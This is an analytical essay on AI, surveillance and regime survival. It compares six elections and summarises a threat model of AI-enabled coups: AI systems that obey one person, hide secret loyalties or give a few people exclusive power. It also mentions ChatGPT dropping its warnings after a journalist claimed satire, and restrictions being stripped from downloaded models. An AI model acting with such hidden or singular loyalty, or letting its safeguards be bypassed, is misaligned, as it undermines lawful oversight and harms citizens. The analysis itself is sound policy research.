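An army that can remove a ruler also gains power of its own. Bangladesh's army stayed on the streets for almost two years and held magistrates' powers from September 2024, according to Prothom Alo's *Army deployed in the field to return to barracks by June*. It withdrew in June 2026, after an elected government had taken office, but returned to six districts a week later to prevent gatherings by Hasina's banned party, according to Daily Sabah's *Bangladesh deploys army before ousted AL's founding anniversary*. In Egypt,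 the army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, then overthrew his elected successor in 2013.

The soldiers' refusal led to an election in Bangladesh, but the new government inherited Hasina's surveillance system and has kept much of what she built. In February 2026 an official review committee proposed abolishing the NTMC, Jago News reported. The elected government later approved 950 million taka (about $8 million) of new equipment to help the NTMC block and filter online content, according to Prothom Alo. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2026) reports that parliament weakened the national human rights commission in September and replaced a notorious paramilitary force with essentially the same force under a new name.

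### How many refusals are enough

Suppose a ruler has 10,000 police and soldiers in the capital and needs 6,000 of them to put down a protest. He fails if more than 40% refuse. If machines can do the work of 3,000 people, he needs only 3,000 police and soldiers, so he fails only if more than 70% refuse. If machines can do the work of 6,000, he succeeds even if everyone refuses.

Partial automation may help him more than these figures suggest, because people decide partly on what they expect others to do. Naunihal Singh's study of coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers mainly want to end up on the winning side. Suppose an officer who dislikes his orders expects half of his colleagues to refuse. Without machines, their refusal would stop the crackdown, and he could safely join them. If machines did the work of 3,000, the crackdown would go ahead anyway and he would face a court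 martial for refusing. He may now obey, though he dislikes the order just as much, and others who reason the same way will obey too.

Machines also create a small group of people whom the ruler can't do without. If 200 technicians keep the machines running and half of them walk out, he may need 6,000 people again. He can pay 200 technicians very well and choose them for their loyalty, so they restrain him less than a whole army would. But a few of them could also disable the machines secretly, whereas a soldier who refuses an order usually has to do it in front of his commander.

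Bangladesh shows that which force refuses can matter more than how many people do. Most of the police obeyed to the end, but the government still fell because the army, the only force that could have stopped so large a march, didn't act. Replacing the police with machines wouldn't have saved Hasina's government unless the machines could also have stopped the march.

### AI that obeys one person

Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could end that dependence.

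The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one person or small group instead of the law or an institution. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

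The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but would act for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leaders of AI companies are the most likely source, and that outsiders might not detect it. If a weak democracy buys its systems abroad, its police or army might ultimately answer to a foreigner.

The third is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. A ruler who imports AI is unlikely to have this advantage over the rest of the world, but he might have it over his own opposition if he can keep them from using the best systems.

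An elected leader could use these advantages without a sudden coup. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI workers would let a leader apply tax or licensing rules to every opponent while sparing his friends. He could then replace officials who might resist or leak, including those at bodies meant to check him, such as an election commission. AI advisers could help him find legal loopholes and win large majorities. In the report's example, he finally blames a cyberattack on a foreign power, claims emergency powers and dissolves the legislature, and by then few people are in a position to refuse.

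Much of this would be easier in a weak democracy than in the established ones that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mainly have in mind, because the government may already control the courts and the legislature. Officials and soldiers would then be among the last restraints, and AI would remove those too.

One of the report's proposed remedies, training AI systems to follow the law so that military robots would refuse to join a coup, also works less well there. Where the ruler can change the law, such robots would obey whatever his parliament had passed. Bangladesh's 1943 police regulations let police fire lethal ammunition to disperse an unlawful assembly when necessary to protect property. A robot that followed those rules might have opened fire on 5 August, when most soldiers did not. Other recommendations would remain more effective if the law changed, such as buying from several suppliers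 and making sure that no single person can command enough machines to seize power.

All three risks depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. AI models have since become much better at office work and programming, but no army or police force has machines that can hold a road against a crowd without people. Police do have remote-controlled equipment. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers. Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion fired tear gas at protesters from helicopters, using 738 shells by its own count. Drones need fewer people than helicopters, and operators who never face the crowd may be less reluctant to use force, but they can still refuse.

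Cost is another obstacle for now. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could cut this to below $1. At $18, running 3,000 robots for eight hours a day would cost about $158 million a year, not far short of what Bangladesh spent on surveillance in a decade. At $1, it would cost less than $9 million. The robots would also need to be able to do the job, which today's can't.

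AI will probably be able to replace officials sooner than soldiers, because officials do much of their work on a computer. In India's voter roll revision, officers had to sign thousands of notices that software had prompted. A government could remove even that step, and then no officer would be there to refuse to sign or to show the list to a journalist. Current AI makes enough mistakes that removing human approval would be risky for a hospital or a tax office, but a ruler may not mind mistakes that mostly hurt his opponents' voters.

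### Watching the officers

A ruler could use AI to watch his officers long before machines can replace them. Hasina's intelligence agencies had to investigate each candidate's family and politics themselves. A language model could search an officer's messages, calls and social media for signs of doubt, and repeat the search every week.

Such a search would face a different form of the calibration dilemma. Suppose 500 of 5,000 officers would refuse to fire on a crowd. A system that identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would list 400 reluctant officers and 450 obedient ones. Dismissing all 850 would anger hundreds of loyal people with weapons and military training. The ruler could instead post them far from the capital, which would cause less resentment. Bangladesh's government did this, without AI, to officers it distrusted.

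If 3,000 of the 5,000 would refuse, the list would be much more accurate, with 2,400 reluctant officers and 200 others. But the ruler couldn't run an army after removing more than half of its officers. Monitoring therefore helps him most when few officers are disloyal, and much less during a mass uprising. Officers also may not know how they will react until someone orders them to shoot. A system trained on their messages from June could easily miss those who changed their minds in August.

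AI may be better at checking whether officers have obeyed. Much of the resistance in Bangladesh was tacit, and a commander who interprets "miscreants" narrowly can later claim that he followed orders. Body cameras, vehicle trackers and software that reviews the recordings would make such resistance harder to hide. Some American police departments already use AI to review body-camera recordings for rude or unlawful conduct. A government could use similar software to find units that let crowds through.

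But officers can resist being watched, and a ruler needs their cooperation to install the system. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on Zero Trust, an AI system that Chinese authorities had tested in 30 counties and cities to find corrupt officials. It had identified 8,721 of them since 2012, but many local governments had stopped using it because it made officials uncomfortable.

Constant monitoring could also deprive the ruler of honest advice. On 3 August, Zaman's officers told him they didn't want to shoot. Officers who expect software to report every doubt will claim to be loyal until they refuse an order. Fear may still keep many of them obedient, so a ruler could reasonably accept this risk, but he would have less warning if the army turned against him.

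### Suppliers with rules

Most weak democracies import their AI, so a foreign company may be able to refuse government demands that an officer would be too frightened to refuse. American AI companies publish rules on how customers may use their models. Anthropic's rules, for example, prohibit using its models to censor content on a government's behalf and restrict many kinds of surveillance.

Companies enforce such rules with mixed success. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used its models to work on a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries and reporting on them to Chinese authorities. But the tool apparently ran at least partly on Llama, a Meta model that anyone could download, so the ban may only have slowed its development. Models can also fail to detect the political purpose of a request. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international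 market for digital surveillance* cites a test by the broadcaster France 24 in which ChatGPT helped a journalist imitate Iranian propaganda videos. It warned him once, then gave no further warnings after he said the video was satire.

Companies often learn of abuses from journalists. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the article. Cellebrite, which sold Serbia's police their phone-unlocking equipment, suspended some Serbian customers only after Amnesty International published its findings.

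A company that refuses its own government may lose the work to a competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department moved to stop using Anthropic's products, and within a day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement kept similar limits, so the refusal may have influenced the terms even though it didn't stop the department from finding another supplier.

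### Sanctions and export controls

Governments can also forbid their companies to sell. In 2019 the United States restricted American exports to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Dahua, because of repression in Xinjiang. This made it harder for Dahua to buy American parts but didn't stop it from selling to others, and Georgia's interior ministry ordered Dahua cameras five years later. Controls on advanced chips can limit who trains or runs the largest models, but they do less to stop governments from matching faces from street cameras, which takes far less computing power.

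Bangladesh shows how a buyer can get around a supplier's refusal. Cellebrite said in 2021 that it had stopped selling there. The next year, according to Haaretz, a company in Cyprus run by a former Israeli intelligence officer supplied Bangladesh's National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre with a vehicle for intercepting phone traffic. Bangladesh doesn't recognise Israel, but Dhaka Stream reports that its government spent at least $40 million on Israeli surveillance technology and often bought through intermediaries in third countries.

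Sanctions on people may work better than controls on products. In December 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on the Rapid Action Battalion, which Bangladeshi rights groups have linked to more than 800 alleged killings since 2009, and on several current and former commanders. Reported killings by the battalion fell sharply afterwards, but it still took part in the violence of July 2024, when the government's survival was at stake. Like the threat of exclusion from UN peacekeeping, such sanctions give officers a personal reason to refuse orders, and the ruler can't remove that reason by finding another supplier.

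### Another seller

The chance that every supplier refuses a government falls quickly as the number of suppliers grows. If each independently refuses 80% of the time, five suppliers will all refuse only about 33% of the time. If a sixth sells to anyone, the government always gets what it wants, though perhaps later or at a higher price.

A government refused by one supplier may be able to buy from another. Chinese companies have supplied Iran with face recognition and internet filtering equipment, and Iran has also bought FindFace, a Russian face recognition program, according to investigations that Global Voices cites. Georgia's face recognition also came from Moscow. Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy such technology from China. Russia's Sberbank now offers poorer countries language models that take account of "local values". But these sellers aren't fully independent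 of one another. In 2024 as many as 80% of the cameras in use in Russia were Chinese-made, often under Russian brands. China could probably make it much harder for Russia to export this technology, but it has little reason to do so to protect a foreign opposition.

A government may not need a willing seller to get a language model. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download a copy, remove its restrictions and keep using it even if the developer objects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The hardware to run one of the largest open-weight models costs perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, and smaller models need much less.

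A four-month lag matters only for tasks that the latest open model can't do. Models that anyone can already download are good enough to search call transcripts for opponents' plans or write thousands of posts, so refusing to supply a better one gains the opposition almost nothing. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about superhuman systems, and they expect that once AI speeds up its own development, a lag of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability. Open models might also fall further behind if developers decide that the strongest systems are too dangerous to publish.

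Refusal also has different effects on different products.

| What the government uses | What the supplier can do after the sale | How easily the government can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| AI service on a foreign company's computers | Cut off access at once | Within weeks, if it has data, staff and another provider |
| Phone-unlocking tools and spyware | Withhold updates, so that newer phones become safe | Through other sellers, at a high price |
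| Face recognition on the ministry's own computers | Withhold updates and repairs | Slowly, but the old version keeps working |
| Street cameras | Very little | Easily |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Nothing | No need to |

Timing can make even a replaceable supplier important. Suppose a ministry needs three months to move its phone monitoring to another provider. Losing access two years before an election would be a nuisance, but losing it the day after a stolen election could leave the ministry without the system while crowds were gathering. The company would have to act within days, probably on disputed evidence. A ruler who expects a supplier to cut him off will choose systems that run on his own computers, even if they are somewhat worse.

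Supplier refusal is therefore a weak restraint on current surveillance and propaganda. It can delay a government, raise its costs or deny it the best tools, but the government will usually still have adequate ones. An army's refusal is much harder to get around because a ruler can't quickly replace an army.

Foreign companies may also refuse for reasons unrelated to protecting a country's citizens. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, from its own email and documents after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not imposed them. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A company that could switch off a ministry's AI could put the same pressure on an honestly elected government.

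## When governments with AI tools lost, and when they did not

Governments that want surveillance and propaganda tools can usually get them, even if some suppliers refuse to sell. Several governments that had such tools have still lost power. The table compares six contests since 2023. It includes some tools that don't need AI, such as spyware, because governments use them alongside AI tools and rarely reveal which ones contain AI.

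| Contest | Surveillance and AI tools | Could the opposition compete? | Trustworthy count? | Security forces | Foreign leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2023 | Pegasus spyware, until about 2022 | Yes, against hostile state media | Yes | Never tested | Strong (EU funds withheld) | Ruling party lost and left |
| Hungary, 2026 | Police face recognition, AI campaign videos | Yes, against hostile state media | Yes | Never tested | Strong (EU funds frozen) | Ruling party lost and left |
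| Bangladesh, 2024 | Mass phone interception, spyware | No, main rivals boycotted after mass arrests | No | Police shot at crowds, army finally refused | Some (sanctions, UN peacekeeping) | Prime minister fled |
| Venezuela, 2024 | App for reporting protesters, synthetic newsreaders | Partly, with a substitute candidate | No, but the opposition had tally sheets | Loyal | Weak (sanctions already in place) | President stayed until American forces seized him |
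| Georgia, from 2024 | Face recognition on street cameras | Partly, with leaders later jailed | Disputed | Loyal | Some (EU candidacy) | Ruling party still in power |
| Uganda, 2026 | Street cameras with face recognition | Partly, amid arrests | No | Loyal | Weak | President re-elected |

All six governments had surveillance tools, so simply having them can't explain why three fell and three didn't.

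### Poland, October 2023

The Law and Justice party (PiS) had governed Poland since 2015. It had turned public television into a party mouthpiece, filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own choices, and spied on its opponents. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times between April and October 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. State television broadcast doctored versions of his stolen messages before the vote.

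PiS beat Brejza's coalition by 16 percentage points in that election, so the spyware probably didn't decide the result. Four years later the party finished first again, with 35% of the vote, but lost because three opposition groups together won 54% and 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. International observers found that voters had a real choice, though state media and public money gave PiS a clear advantage. Turnout was 74%, the highest since the end of communism.

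President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, gave the party the first chance to form a government, which delayed the handover by several weeks. But he didn't question the count, and PiS couldn't find the 231 votes it needed in parliament. Donald Tusk became prime minister on 13 December.

Poland is a weaker test of surveillance than it looks, because Pegasus's supplier had reportedly ended the country's licence by 2022. Voters removed a government that had spied on its opponents but may have since lost its best tool for doing so. The election campaign also involved very little AI. The best-known example came from the opposition, which cloned the prime minister's voice to read out leaked emails and at first didn't label the recording as artificial.

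### Uganda, January 2026

Yoweri Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986. His government bought a network of street cameras from Huawei for about $126 million. Officials also got into the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and politician, and used them to disrupt his rallies. In November 2020, at least 54 people died in protests that followed an arrest of Wine. Police arrested more than 800 people after the protests and said they had used the cameras to find some of them.

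Wine ran again in 2026. Another long-standing challenger, Kizza Besigye, was in prison on treason charges after men abducted him in Kenya in 2024. The authorities arrested hundreds of Wine's supporters before the vote. The Supreme Court had ruled in January 2025 that military courts couldn't try civilians, but within months parliament passed a law letting them do so again.

Two days before the election, the government cut off the internet. On polling day, machines that check voters' fingerprints and faces failed in many places, and the electoral commission told officials to use the paper voter roll. Museveni said a machine had rejected his fingerprints before accepting his face. The commission announced that he had won 72% of the vote and Wine 25%.

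Wine rejected the result but couldn't publish evidence comparable to Venezuela's tally sheets, partly because the shutdown stopped party agents from sending photographs of result forms from their polling stations. African observers, led by former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, criticised the shutdown and said that arrests and abductions had spread fear. The army chief, Museveni's son, later claimed that his forces had killed 30 opposition supporters, whom he called terrorists, and detained 2,000.

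It is unknown how much face recognition contributed to any of this. In 2006 the government also had soldiers and a commission it had appointed, so it could have done most of what it did in 2026. Cutting off the internet even reduced what it could monitor, since people who aren't online leave fewer messages to read. The government would have had less reason to cut off the internet if it had trusted its surveillance to contain the opposition.

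### Opponents, counts and soldiers

In Poland and Hungary, the opposition could campaign across the country and officials counted the votes honestly. Surveillance didn't stop either opposition from organising. Hungary's Tisza party recruited around 50,000 volunteers, according to Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar's Victory* (2026). *Breaking the Spell*, a review of the election by the democracy network D-Hub, reports that they worked through more than 2,500 semi-independent local groups. The honest count would have helped Tisza much less if fear of the police had kept most of those volunteers at home.

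An honest count also makes defying the result riskier. Neither Orbán nor PiS ordered soldiers to keep them in power, so nobody knows whether the soldiers would have obeyed. Both could probably see that an attempt would fail. Venezuela's rulers faced equally clear evidence of defeat in 2024, but they expected the army to support them, and it did.

Of the three governments that fell, only Bangladesh's faced an opposition with no real chance of winning an election, so its fall depended entirely on the army's refusal. There was no comparable refusal in Georgia, Uganda or Venezuela.

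The table leaves out what each ruler could expect after leaving office. According to the self-enforcement theory, a ruler who would be safe after a defeat needs better odds of success before he will try to stay in power. PiS remained the largest opposition party, and the candidate it backed, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in 2025. Maduro faced an American indictment. This difference could explain some of the outcomes that the table seems to link to the vote count or the soldiers.

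### Linkage and leverage

Poland and Hungary also had the strongest ties to the West. Levitsky and Way distinguish two kinds of Western influence. *Leverage* is how vulnerable a government is to outside pressure for democracy. It is low if the country is large, if it has another powerful patron, or if Western governments want something else from it more than democracy. *Linkage* is the density of a country's ties to the United States and the European Union, such as trade, migration, education, media and membership of organisations.

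Leverage alone tends to achieve little more than an election that foreigners will accept. Linkage also affects the conditions around the election. Judges and business owners who trade, study, travel and have reputations abroad lose more personally when their country becomes isolated. Foreign journalists are also more likely to notice a small abuse, such as a change to broadcasting rules. Levitsky and Way found that linkage was the better predictor of democratisation.

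Poland's largest independent television group, TVN, is an example of both. In 2021 PiS's majority passed a law that would have forced TVN's American owner to sell control. The United States objected and Duda vetoed the law, so TVN was still broadcasting independently in 2023. The American government had leverage, but it would have had much less reason to use it over this law if TVN's owner hadn't been American.

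The EU had more to withhold from Hungary, and in 2022 it began holding back funds because of concerns about corruption, the courts and minority rights. When the new government took over in 2026, it set out to recover €16.4 billion, according to *Breaking the Spell*. That is more than €1,700 per person.

Orbán changed some rules on the courts to get the frozen EU money, but he didn't restore the independence of Hungary's institutions. The European Commission released about €10 billion in December 2023 after those changes, a day before a summit at which he was threatening to block EU membership talks with Ukraine. With much of the money still frozen, his government later set up an office to investigate foreign-funded organisations and banned Pride marches. Conceding more would have weakened the system that kept him in office, and much of the harm from refusing fell on other people.

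But those people could vote. *Breaking the Spell* counts the frozen funds among the economic problems that made Orbán vulnerable. At the discussion that Visegrad Insight summarised, András Simor saw restoring access to the funds as one of three quick ways to revive growth, and another speaker listed relations with the EU among voters' concerns. If these accounts are right, the EU's pressure worked mostly by giving voters another reason to remove the government, which can work only where voters are able to remove it. Nobody can say how many votes Orbán lost because of the frozen funds, since Hungary also had high inflation and a scandal over a pardon.

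Outside pressure had much less effect in Georgia. The EU cut direct aid to the government, and the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on senior officials. But Georgian Dream had already shown that it would give up progress towards EU membership to keep control. Hungary, itself a weak democracy, also joined Slovakia in blocking EU sanctions on Georgian officials in December 2024.

Uganda has fewer ties to the West, and Western governments have had other priorities there, such as keeping Ugandan troops in Somalia. The World Bank stopped new lending to Uganda in 2023 over a harsh anti-gay law, then resumed it in June 2025 with the law still in force. Two months later, Uganda agreed to accept some migrants the United States wanted to deport. A ruler who is useful to Western governments in these ways has less reason to fear criticism of his elections.

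The United States has also given up much of its leverage. In March 2025 it cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had paid for election observers and independent sample counts in many countries. The agency closed that July, and in the same month the State Department told its embassies not to comment on whether foreign elections were fair unless the United States had a clear interest in doing so. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave dozens of international bodies, including International IDEA and the Venice Commission, which advise governments on elections and constitutional law.

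These cuts affect the count most directly. An opposition party can train its own witnesses, as Venezuela's did, but a neutral group's sample count is more convincing to people who distrust every party. Cuts to Western aid don't affect China's loans for surveillance systems, so governments may have an easier time paying for cameras than civil society groups have paying for observers.

Poland and Hungary may be poor guides to what voters elsewhere can do, because both were in the EU, which most weak democracies will never join.

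### Poland's Pegasus inquiry

When a government loses, its successor inherits the tools or the records of their use. In April 2024 Poland's new prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, reported that three agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The annual number of targets rose from six in 2017 to 162 in 2021, then fell to nine in 2022. Some of the targets were probably legitimate suspects. Judges had approved many of the operations, apparently without being told what Pegasus could do, so the legal requirement for judicial approval did little to restrain the agencies.

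Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in January 2024. That September the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the PiS majority had chosen, ruled that the committee's mandate was unconstitutional. The government and the committee rejected the ruling, but former officials cited it when they refused to testify. The police eventually brought a former head of the internal security agency before the committee.

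Zbigniew Ziobro, who was justice minister when Poland bought Pegasus, avoided the committee for longer. In January 2025 the police detained him and took him to parliament, but the committee had closed its session shortly before he arrived. It asked a court to jail him for 30 days, and the court refused. He testified only in September 2025, after the police detained him again.

The criminal cases focus on a fund for crime victims, from which the justice ministry had transferred 25 million zloty (about €6 million) to help buy Pegasus. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former deputy minister, Michał Woś, over the transfer. In November 2025 parliament lifted Ziobro's immunity so that prosecutors could charge him with 26 offences, most of them concerning other uses of the fund. Both men deny wrongdoing. Ziobro was already in Hungary when he lost his immunity, and Orbán's government gave him asylum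 there in January 2026. At that point, more than two years after the election, no court had convicted a former minister over Pegasus.

Prosecutors can more easily prove that an official misused a fund than that surveillance was unjustified, because the reasons for surveillance are secret and a judge has usually signed the order. But prosecuting the misuse of a fund does little to stop a future government from buying similar spyware with money from the right budget. Poland also needs a better surveillance law. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2024 that the existing rules violated the right to privacy, partly because people had no effective way to challenge secret surveillance. Any new law needs the president's signature, and Tusk's coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto. Although PiS is out of government, a friendly court and president can still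 slow both the inquiry and reform.

### Hungary's face recognition law

Hungary's new government faces few such obstacles. Tisza has used its two-thirds majority, which is enough to change the constitution, to reshape the presidency, the Constitutional Court and the judiciary. It could repeal a surveillance law in days.

On 18 March 2025, Orbán's majority passed *Act III of 2025* (2025), which banned any assembly that breached the restrictions on showing homosexuality to children. The government used the ban to prohibit Pride marches. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's proposal for repeal, *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), describes the penalties. Taking part after a police warning became a petty offence, and the tax authority collects an unpaid fine after 30 days even if the person has appealed, much as in Georgia.

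The act also expanded police use of face recognition. Police could previously run automated searches only for crimes and for petty offences punishable by detention. From 15 April 2025, they could run them for any petty offence, so the searches now cover people who drop litter as well as people who march.

Parliament authorised the central system in 2016 for use against terrorists and international criminals. It builds face profiles from photographs in identity cards, driving licences, passports and other records, so it already covers most Hungarians, according to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026). The government only had to change one clause of a law to use it against demonstrators.

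Despite the threat, Budapest Pride in June 2025 drew the largest crowd in its history, which the organisers put at 350,000 to 400,000 (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). The police took no action against ordinary participants, though prosecutors later charged the mayor of Budapest and the organiser of a march in Pécs.

Georgia's experience was different, probably because its police kept sending out fines. Hungary's marchers faced a threat on a single day, less than a year before an election. Fining even one in ten of them would have angered tens of thousands of voters. But Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ) told Qubit that the cameras had partly worked, because people had learned that they could be identified later if they took part.

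In April 2026, after Orbán's defeat, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the restrictions on showing homosexuality broke EU law. In June the police allowed the Pride march, though the law still allowed a ban. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to rewrite the restrictions so that they cover content that could seriously harm a child's development, whatever its subject. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports that Magyar presented the change as stronger child protection that would also bring Hungary into line with EU rules.

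Because the ban on assemblies depends on those restrictions, the October vote probably leaves it with little to prohibit. The vote doesn't appear to have changed the rules on face recognition. Világgazdaság's *„Köszönik a pedofilok* (2026) describes a package covering subjects such as harmful media content, access to criminal records and babies left in hospitals, and mentions no change to police powers. Qubit had reported in early September that the new government hadn't touched the face recognition law. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch welcomed the vote but told The Journal that Orbán-era laws needed further changes (*Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years*, 2026). The police can therefore very likely still use face recognition to search for anyone suspected of a petty offence, including at a protest about something else.

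Other instruments of the old government disappeared much sooner. Parliament abolished the office that investigated organisations with foreign funding, which Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) calls a key step towards restoring the rule of law. In July the health minister unscrewed a face recognition camera from a hospital wall in front of reporters. It was part of a system the previous government had bought to check when hospital staff came and went. Danó's *Leszerelték a kórházi arcfelismerő kamerákat* (2026) reports that the ministry had switched off this function and would reuse the cameras for security elsewhere.

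The office had harassed groups that Tisza did not want to harass, and the hospital system annoyed doctors and nurses the new minister needed. But any government can find a use for a police search tool, and the people it harms are hard to identify. Szabó warned against judging such a power by how people expect a popular government to use it, though he also thought the government deserved some more time.

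EU pressure may matter here too. Parliament changed the restrictions on content after a court ruled against them, but no EU court has ruled on the face recognition clause. *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, an analysis published under TASZ's English initials, HCLU, argues that police can add new pictures to the system and get automatic matches quickly enough for the searches to count as "real-time" identification, which the EU's AI Act largely bans. If the searches count as retrospective, the act allows them under stricter rules. In July, TASZ (2026) also proposed limits on police face recognition at assemblies.

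Poland's government has investigated its predecessor's surveillance but lacks the votes to override a president who opposes reform. Hungary's government has the votes to change this law but, at least until October, had not done so. In Bangladesh, too, the elected government kept much of what it inherited. An election can remove a ruler but leave the tools in place, and the next ruler may use them with less restraint.

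### What six cases can support

Other cases could lead to a different conclusion. These six are well documented, partly because something dramatic happened in each. A quiet election in which surveillance discouraged a strong candidate from standing would be easy to miss.

Six cases are also too few to separate the causes. Even if each of the five explanatory columns had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. Poland and Hungary both had competitive oppositions, honest vote counts and strong foreign leverage, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

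Some patterns will appear by luck. Suppose a feature unrelated to the outcome is present in three of the six countries. There are 20 ways to choose three countries from six, so the feature has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three governments that fell and the same chance of matching the three that survived. With five unrelated features like this, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 41%. In the table, loyal security forces match survival perfectly. There are good reasons to think this isn't luck, but the table adds little to them. The match is also partly true by definition, because observers tend to call an army loyal when the ruler it serves survives a crisis.

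The six cases are also limited as evidence about newer AI tools. Poland voted in 2023, and Bangladesh mostly used ordinary interception equipment. There is no public evidence that any of the six governments used language models to search its citizens' calls on a large scale, though by late 2026 a ministry with money and data could easily do so. A government that already has a loyal army and a dishonest vote count would gain less from such searches than one in Hungary's position, which needs to find and discourage tens of thousands of volunteers without openly arresting them.

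These problems weaken claims about how often something happens more than claims that it can happen, since one good case is enough to establish the latter. Hungary shows that a government with a face recognition law, AI propaganda and a dominant media system can lose an election and leave office. Venezuela shows that a ruler can stay in power despite convincing evidence that he stole an election. The six cases also fit a broader pattern in which surveillance and propaganda don't save a ruler when opponents can organise, officials count votes honestly and he can't rely on force. But the evidence for that pattern comes from Poland and Hungary, both EU members, so applying it to Kenya or the Philippines is only a reasonable guess.

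A larger study would need many more elections than are likely to be available. Suppose incumbents in electoral autocracies lose 25% of elections without AI surveillance and 15% with it. Researchers would need about 250 elections of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. V-Dem counts 57 electoral autocracies. If each holds a national election every five years, there would be about 11 a year. Collecting 500 would take more than 40 years, and the tools would be very different long before then.

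Researchers could learn more quickly by counting events that recur within each election. They could record how many people stand as candidates, attend meetings, give money and watch the count in each district, before and after the police there begin using face recognition. The timing of the rollout would have to depend on something other than unrest, such as the order in which a contractor reaches each town, or researchers would mistake a government's fear of losing for an effect of its cameras. They would also need records of how often police use a system, because a government may own one for years before using it on crowds, as Georgia's did. Researchers should rate the independence of the electoral commission and the loyalty of the army before the vote, so that the outcome can't influence the ratings.
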